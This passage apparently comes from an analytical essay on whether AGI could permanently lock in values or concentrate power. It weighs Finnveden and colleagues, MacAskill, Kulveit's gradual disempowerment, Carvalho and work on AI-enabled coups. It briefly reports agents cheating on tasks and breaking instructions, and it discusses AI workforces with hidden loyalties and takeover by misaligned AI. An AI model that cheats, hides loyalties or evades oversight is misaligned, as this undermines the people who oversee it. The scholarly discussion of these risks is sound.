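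Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, is sceptical that digital minds would have stable values. Software is immortal in the relevant sense, yet programmers keep changing what it does, and it "consistently rots" as the systems around it change. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values would sit in a separate module that learning left unchanged. The fresh copies partly address this doubt, because they don't require such a module. But a thousand-year-old copy would need a long briefing before it could judge anything, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting some copies advise on how to brief the others, which would reduce this influence but not remove it.

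A vote among AI systems also has the same weakness as seven copies in one building. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a hundred of them could all make the same mistake. They can also influence one another, as Vaid's agents did when most of them copied a cheat they had seen a teammate get away with. Keeping the copies apart would prevent this influence, but it would not fix a flaw they all had from the start.

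This step requires aligned AI, which developers cannot yet build reliably. Many of Vaid's agents broke their instructions within a single task, so we can't assume that today's methods would hold for centuries. *AGI and Lock-in* describes AI alignment as an unsolved problem and notes that research so far has produced many arguments that it could be very difficult.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. The AI's values could also differ a little from its makers' values. For example, an AI that enforces a weapons ban need not settle every borderline case as its makers would have. And an institution with no serious rivals could use alignment methods too slow and expensive for a company in a competitive market.

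But only an institution that is already dominant has that last advantage. Developers racing to become dominant would have to align their AI under competitive pressure. If the developers failed, Finnveden and colleagues think the result would more likely be rule by misaligned AI systems, with goals that nobody had chosen, than a return to ordinary politics.

### Removing the four causes of instability

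The third step concerns the outside world. Here *AGI and Lock-in* returns to the four things that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion.

Foreign intervention would end if one government or alliance ruled the whole world. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. They add that a world government has not been technically possible for very long, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. That is fair, but they assume the hardest political step, which is getting enough of the world to want such a government.

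Ageing would no longer end a ruler's time in power if AI systems ruled, since they can move to new hardware, or if medicine could keep human rulers alive. This would preserve a regime's values only if the rulers also kept their views and stayed in power. Sandberg estimates that dictators who didn't age would rule only about four years longer on average, which suggests that most would still lose power to rivals.

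New technology could stop destabilising governments once people had invented everything important, a point that philosophers call technological maturity. Nobody knows how far away that is. Finnveden and colleagues think technology could stop being a threat much earlier, because no invention would enable a small faction to defeat an institution with unlimited numbers of loyal AI systems. The institution would still have to notice each dangerous invention in time. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world than in one with many separate governments.

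Rebellion would fail if aligned AI did the work of the soldiers and officials whose defection has ended past regimes. An institution could also assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together may have as much computing power as a human brain. At that rate, constant surveillance would cost $88,000 per person per year, or some $700 trillion for the whole world, about seven times its annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the surveillance would cost under $900 per person per year after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues expect far less surveillance to be enough, as long as it stopped people from building powerful weapons, raising a rival army or escaping into space to found a new civilisation.

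Natural disasters would be a smaller problem. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption threatens humanity mainly because dust could block the sun and kill crops, but AI systems don't need food. The institution might eventually meet an alien civilisation, but probably not for billions of years.

An institution would have to remove nearly all of these dangers, because those that remained would determine how long it lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 1 percent chance each year of falling to each of the four causes. If AI removed three of them completely, the regime would still have a 1 percent chance of falling each year, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If AI cut the total annual risk to 0.01 percent, the regime would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million. A modest reduction in each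 cause, of the kind that surveillance studies might detect, would therefore fall far short of supporting the argument.

### Constitutions, copies and designed successors

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a government might combine these steps. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It would then design every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult this AGI when the meaning was unclear. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions had not drifted.

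One country could do this within its own borders. Two countries could also use the method to bind each other to a treaty, if each could verify what the other's robots would do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that such a treaty might continue even if both sides came to regret it. Human governments can always agree to drop a treaty that neither wants.

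MacAskill's essay also describes ways values could last without a written constitution. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or to train an AI that closely imitated him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could continue indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict. If each copy of Stalin wanted to be in charge, the Politburo might not be very stable. Hanson adds that immortality gives nobody a monopoly on power, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing with each other.

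Successors might be more dependable if their preferences were designed. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supported the regime, and would not need to spy on it. The regime's values also would not fade with the next generation the way the effects of Nazi schooling did.

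This does not require a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that designed its successors to share its current morals could end that progress without meaning to.

People might also redesign themselves. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to become permanently certain that a particular faith is true, whatever the evidence. Others might do something similar under social pressure, to prove that they would never tolerate racism or communism, for example. The most durable preferences would include a wish to keep them, such as wanting to obey one's teacher and to go on wanting that. Redesigning AI systems and emulations would mean editing software, but redesigning biological people would require a far better understanding of the brain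 than anyone has now.

### Competition between governments

Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, but he regards lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he agrees that technology could remove death, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change. Competition between societies could remain a cause, because a government with complete control at home could still face an attack from abroad.

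Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first country with advanced AI might get so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. The major powers might agree to divide up space and leave one another alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill makes a similar point about defence in his Forethought essay, but concedes that on Earth, periods when defence had the advantage have always ended. Attackers eventually found ways to overcome both castles and trenches.

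If two economies grow by the same percentage each year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider how an early lead could grow if growth itself sped up. In their example, an economy's size after *t* years is *e* raised to the power *t*², and one of two economies on this path is a year ahead. When the rival has been growing for *t* years, the leader is *e*^(2*t* + 1) times larger, which is about 20 times after one year and 150 times after two. The lead would grow this way only if the rival could not copy or steal the leader's technology and the leader's growth did not hit a limit.

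Hanson has long doubted that one AI project could leave everyone else behind so quickly, and thinks MacAskill's book offers no other plausible route to world domination. On this view, competition continues, but it could still settle the future. If the societies that work hardest and expand fastest always win, they may end up everywhere, whatever anyone wanted. Karnofsky therefore distinguishes three futures: one in which governments fix whatever they like, one in which competition produces a predictable result, and one that stays unpredictable. He is "far from confident" about the argument, but thinks that even the possibility of choosing between these futures would make this century unusually important.

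### Would anyone want permanence?

A ruler who could fix a society's values forever might decide not to. Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they couldn't change if they later changed their minds. Some people who think about shaping AI have argued strongly against locking in values. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors we can't yet see.

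The people who end up with power may not be so modest. MacAskill lists rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs, from Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, to Pol Pot. Power is useful for almost any purpose, so even a liberal government might entrench itself for fear of what fascists would do in its place. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AI made wars and political upheavals come faster, even leaders who wanted only to survive for their natural lifetimes might need a very stable government. Once they had one, they could make it last longer with little extra effort.

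Lock-in also becomes more likely over time, because an open society can lock in its values at any point and may then never reopen. If the chance of this were 0.1 percent a year, a figure invented for illustration, the probability that a society had locked itself in would be 63 percent after a thousand years and over 99 percent after five thousand. The calculation assumes a constant yearly chance, which people could reduce by making lock-in harder. However, Finnveden and colleagues would say that a society that made lock-in permanently unlikely had already stabilised something important about itself.

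### What might happen first

AGI might unsettle values and governments long before anyone could use it to preserve them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. At that pace, leaders would have little time to plan for the next million years, and they could easily lose power by making a mistake.

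Organised resistance might also prevent lock-in. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval that people start because they expect a technological one. Workers who fear for their jobs, or citizens who fear surveillance, might force governments to restrict AI before it gains the abilities that lock-in requires. Countries with different institutions would probably respond differently, which would make a single world order less likely. Jedlička is criticising scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence to AI and does not discuss *AGI and Lock-in*, but the criticism applies to any forecast in which the public stays passive.

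But resistance can fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect. A government that suppressed a revolt could come out stronger, and Jedlička accepts that this might even set a society's path permanently.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. Kapoor and Narayanan took the same view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, rivals would have time to catch up and citizens time to object, so a sudden, decisive lead would be unlikely.

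This is a stronger objection to MacAskill's view that lock-in could come soon than to the claim that lock-in is possible. Finnveden and colleagues explicitly allow that an institution could become more stable over several generations by learning from its mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues value existing institutions as a source of stability during a turbulent period, though they also call for serious reforms. A legislature or court that slows down AI today can protect people from a hasty decision, but it may also be slow to reverse a bad one.

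### How likely the authors think it is

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps of their argument solid. They are less sure about building aligned AI and keeping its goals from drifting. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but can't show that they have excluded every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. Leaving aside the risk from aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20 percent as fairly robust.

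These figures are estimates of the probability that such a society is possible if AGI exists. The chance that somebody creates such a society must be lower, since it also depends on whether people develop AGI, whether anyone gains enough power, and how they use that power.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, to fall by about a third this century. Suppose the long-run future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, which gives a variance of 2,500. The expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that this century fully determines the outcome and otherwise no change in the odds. It would also fall by a third if events were certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other. His estimate is therefore compatible with a small chance of total lock-in and a large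 chance of something much weaker.

It also includes human extinction and AI takeover, although MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to other events. He relies partly on forecasts from the website Metaculus, which in 2025 gave a 77 percent chance of AGI, as the site defines it, by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. The historical evidence cannot confirm or refute a number like this, because no earlier technology could store a mind or design one to be loyal.

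### Commitments that expire

Preventing lock-in may require a powerful authority, which could itself cause lock-in. In his book, MacAskill proposes that humanity reflect for a long time before taking any irreversible step, and he suggests international rules to stop one country from dominating the others. Hanson objects that central powers strong enough to enforce such rules might lock in values themselves, probably faster than competition would.

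Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes "explicitly temporary commitments" as a partial solution. Every major new law or institution would expire after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people voted to renew it. MacAskill thinks this would be especially useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems, the ownership of resources in space, and the control of an international project to build AGI.

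The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who had agreed to a law would be dead by then, and he held that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". The US Constitution has no expiry clause. Jefferson's reasoning would fail in a world without ageing, because the original voters would still be alive, perhaps with the same opinions, each time the law came up for renewal.

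A more encouraging precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964 and started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, which took effect in 1973. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, partly because everyone knew those countries could ask for more in a second negotiation.

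The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a fixed term, but the 1995 conference could only choose how long to extend it, and extended it indefinitely. So a temporary commitment protects better against lock-in if it ends automatically unless people renew it, and if each renewal is also for a limited time. Automatic expiry is unsuitable for some purposes, however. If a ban on engineered plagues expired because governments were arguing about something else, the result could be worse than if the ban lasted too long.

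The right period is also hard to choose. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a 20-year law would have to cope with 200 years of change at the old pace. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work. But if that meant renewing the law every two years, human legislators might have little time to learn how the last version had worked, and would probably rely heavily on advice from AI.

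MacAskill (2025) adds in *Better Futures* that governments and companies might spend enormous sums competing for influence as each deadline approached. A group that expected to lose the vote would also have a reason to seize control beforehand. An expiry date also can't bind a ruler whose army will obey orders after the law has lapsed. The clause is most useful early on, while several governments or companies still control their own AI systems and any of them could refuse to renew.

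## Whether rulers with AI would still need public cooperation

A ruler who wants to ignore an expired law still needs soldiers to obey, officials to turn up for work and taxpayers to pay. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a hypothetical institution that deliberately replaces these people with loyal AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the public could lose its influence over governments even if nobody planned it.

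### Losing influence without a coup

People influence governments and companies deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence simply because governments and companies need them. A government that depends on healthy workers and willing recruits has reasons to look after them, whether or not it cares about them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed may protect people even more than elections do, and that we overlook this protection because every society so far has had it.

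American workers have earned about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other tasks. If AI could do almost every job better and more cheaply, most income would go to whoever owned the AI. Workers would lose their wages and the power to strike, and companies would have less reason to make what workers wanted.

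Competition could bring this about. A company that kept its human managers might lose business to one that replaced them with AI, and a country with a human army might fall behind a rival with an automated one. This could happen even if each decision to use AI made sense to the people who made it and every AI system did what its owner asked.

A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to pay for schools or to please voters. Automated soldiers would not stand aside the way the Shah of Iran's commanders did in 1979. AI might also draft laws too complicated for citizens to understand without their own AI.

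In a mild version of this future, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider this loss of control effectively irreversible because companies with more economic power could influence laws and public opinion, which would bring them still more economic power. This would lock in a power structure without locking in any particular values.

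Jedlička objected that the public might resist in scenarios like this one. But the argument also depends on the historical claim that governments have served people partly because they needed them.

### Soldiers, rioters and the vote

Armies are a good test of that claim, because the number of soldiers a government needed rose and fell with technology. Before the railways, a large army that stayed in one place soon ate everything nearby, and horses hauling food from further away ate much of the load. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways greatly increased the size of armies in the nineteenth century, and that long-range precision weapons made mass armies less desirable in the late twentieth. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, which many histories credit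 with creating the mass army, was a turning point in how many men states mobilised.

Technology therefore seems to have made ordinary men unusually valuable to their governments for a century or so. This did not necessarily win them the vote. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) compared records of conscription and voting rights around the world since the Napoleonic Wars. Conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. It did not protect democracies from coups.

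Britain fits this pattern only in part. It introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. But it had already extended the vote to many more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when it had no conscription. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without asking them to fight. Russia made all classes of men liable for military service in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until after the revolution of 1905. The Soviet Union mobilised tens of millions of people in the Second World War without holding free national elections.

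The end of the mass army also fits the theory poorly. Britain's last conscripts left the army in 1963, and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers, and Britain even lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969. But both governments still needed taxpayers and workers, so this doesn't show what would happen if they needed nobody's cooperation.

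Rulers may also share power because they fear revolution. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that a frightened elite can't calm a crowd just by promising it money, because the elite could break the promise once the crowd had gone home. Giving people the vote makes the promise harder to break. Britain again provides some evidence. Farm labourers smashed threshing machines across southern England in the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, and the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect reformers to Parliament in 1831. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act a year later, but most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

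In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews this research and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. The gun comparison is weak evidence, since gun ownership is a poor measure of how much rulers have to fear. The crowds in Leipzig in 1989, for example, were unarmed. Von Knebel gives more weight to other causes, namely economic growth, the need for large armies and employers' demand for educated workers.

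The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schools after civil conflict to teach children obedience. These governments needed the public's cooperation, and schooling was a way to get it without giving the public more power. Her finding makes education a less convincing example for Kulveit and colleagues, who treat public schooling as something governments provided because they needed capable citizens.

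Slavery is a greater difficulty for the idea that being needed gives people influence. Planters in the American South depended heavily on enslaved people's labour, and they responded by making it harder to free them. Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to cooperate, for example by striking, emigrating or deserting. If AI made refusal harmless to a ruler, people would lose that influence. But many people have never had much of it, even when rulers depended on their work.

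### Governments that live on oil

No government has ever managed without its people's labour, but those funded by oil have come closer than others, because oil brings in a lot of money and employs few people. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a "rentier state". Its rulers can keep taxes low and pay for the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Kulveit and colleagues use the rentier state as a model of a government funded by AI.

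Ross's research review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Haber and Menaldo had come to the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that earlier studies had confused cause and effect, because a badly run autocracy may fail to develop other industries and end up depending on oil. To avoid this mistake, they compared each country with itself over time, using data that began in 1800, and found no sign that oil prevented democracy. They judged that natural resources had either helped democracy or made no difference to it in 45 of the 53 countries that relied on them.

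Andersen and Ross (2014) re-analysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and attributed the disagreement to the period covered. Mexico, in 1918, was the first country to produce $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. Only four countries produced that much in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Most of the two centuries of data therefore provide almost no evidence about oil. They also pointed out that the fact that 45 countries became more democratic, or stayed much the same, proves little without a comparison group. Countries without oil had moved towards democracy further and faster.

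| Period | How often autocracies became democratic |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | At almost the same rate with and without oil |
| After 1980 | More than twice as often in countries producing less than $100 of oil per person |
| After 1980, with a higher threshold | Five times as often in countries producing less than $500 of oil per person |

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking over oil fields from foreign companies in the 1970s. Until then, a handful of firms had kept most of the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little for a dictator until the government received the money. AI might likewise do less to free a government from needing its citizens' cooperation if foreign companies kept most of the profits.

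Their explanation is persuasive, and the result holds for any break between 1982 and 1990, but it doesn't settle the matter. Of the eleven countries that were already significant oil producers in 1960, six border the Persian Gulf. The wave of new democracies after 1980 was strongest in Latin America and eastern Europe, and it may have missed the Gulf for reasons besides oil. Menaldo also continued to argue in a 2016 book that weak institutions lead countries to depend on oil, rather than the reverse.

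Even a firm result would be about autocracies that stayed autocracies. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about democracies, where the record is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. Venezuela held competitive elections on oil money for four decades before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled its democracy.

Oil states still need some workers. When Iranian oil workers went on strike in late 1978, exports collapsed, which helped to bring down the Shah. A government whose revenue came from automated data centres might not have that weakness. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, however, migrants do most of the work and have few political rights, while citizens receive generous benefits even though the economy depends much less on their labour. Citizenship protects people there better than economic usefulness does. But citizens are a small minority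 in both countries, so supporting them costs their rulers relatively little.

### Concentrated wealth and a handful of rulers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, in which AI concentrates wealth and power far more than oil has. In the first stage of this scenario, governments that fear falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from planning, energy and data rules. They also help finance and guard these companies, until the industry and the security services have practically merged.

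With government backing, AI companies can borrow cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses. They can also raise prices, because a firm that has dismissed its accountants and reorganised itself around an AI system has little choice but to pay. Carvalho compares the result to a black hole that swallows much of the world economy. The AI companies could then threaten to take away the AI workforce that other firms, or even whole countries, rely on.

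This would be a drastic change, since no company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Carvalho accepts that the risk would be much smaller if anyone could develop and run advanced AI cheaply. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as currently within a few months of each other, but warns that one company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI began to speed up its own development.

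The next step in Carvalho's argument doesn't depend on the number of AI companies. Feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and factory owners needed workers and customers. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars, pays wages and taxes, and spends the profit on food and cleaners. With advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make machines that farm its land and clean its house. It would then need no workers or customers, and the government would have no sales or wages to tax.

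Such a family would also have less to fear from unrest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance of a revolt in which the family would lose 100. The expected loss is 30, so the family is better off making a concession if giving up 20 would prevent the revolt. If AI-run police cut the chance of a revolt to 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 10 and the family is better off refusing.

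A small group could also take power suddenly. Dictators have always relied on other people to carry out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this constraint, because leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them. Developers might also hide this loyalty from everyone else.

In November 2026 the research group Forethought published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026). The paper puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. If there were a 50 percent chance of both conditions being met (an illustrative figure), this scenario would contribute 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

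Most of the 23 percent comes from routes in which a president, prime minister or dictator takes part. The two most likely are that an autocracy pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or that the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, because a company's government could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

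The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. The model can help keep these judgements consistent, but it adds no independent evidence, and nonplus gives wide ranges around the results. The estimate also doesn't cover every danger in this area. It excludes a country run by a party elite of 200 people, and the future Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which governments and companies carry on with nobody really in control.

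### Whether rights could outlast the need for labour

Retired people show that a group can keep its influence after it stops working. They vote, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions, even though employers and armies need little from them. In the United States, poverty among old people fell from 30 percent in 1967 to 13 percent in 2000, and research that Carvalho cites attributes the whole fall to higher Social Security benefits. But retired people have allies who still work, including their children and everyone who expects to draw a pension one day, and they would lose these allies if nobody worked.

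Taking away an existing right is usually harder than refusing to grant a new one. A president who wanted to abolish elections would have to win over or remove judges, election officials and rivals in the same party, many of whom owe their positions to the current system. The increasing returns that Pierson describes can entrench democracy as well as dictatorship, but they do not make democracy safe. According to figures von Knebel cites, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, even though their governments still needed workers and soldiers.

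Ownership could replace wages as a source of income. Suppose ten people together produce 100 a year. Each earns 6 in wages, and one of them also owns all the capital and receives the other 40. AI then takes over all the work and doubles output to 200, which goes entirely to the owner. The other nine would need 27 percent of output, through shares or taxes, to recover the 54 they used to earn. If output rose tenfold instead, they would need only 5.4 percent.

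Keeping people comfortable might therefore cost the owners very little. But the nine could no longer threaten to strike if the payments stopped. They would be more secure if they owned shares before they lost their jobs, but Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* points out that capital ownership is far more unequal than wages. A government could own shares on everyone's behalf, as Norway's does through its oil fund. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who lived on government payments would depend more than ever on a state that had less need of them.

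Shares and voting rights also depend on enforcement. A court can order a company to pay its shareholders, but somebody has to carry out the order. The AI-enforced constitutions that MacAskill describes could protect elections and property rights as easily as they could enforce a dictator's wishes, if people agreed on the terms while they still had the power to insist on them.

Carvalho recommends acting before a new elite is established. The proposals include filling some seats in the legislature by lottery and using competition policy to limit how much of the economy a company can control, not just the prices it charges. Carvalho also wants rich countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems, so that no foreign company could cut off their access.

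Widely available AI might also give citizens and their representatives new powers. Forethought's Rose Hadshar told podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems. *Liberty by Design* argues that new laws will not be enough to control a government with superintelligent AI, and that legislatures and courts should use AI to expand their oversight. With AI, a parliamentary committee that can now examine only a few of a ministry's contracts might check them all.

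Better information would not always give people more power. Facial recognition already seems to help the Chinese police limit protests, and a government is likely to have more computing power and data than its critics. A citizen with an excellent AI lawyer still needs police who will obey the court. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and giving several groups enough access to AI that they could help prevent a coup. Governments would have to adopt these safeguards while human soldiers can still refuse orders, because a leader with a loyal automated army would have little reason to accept them.
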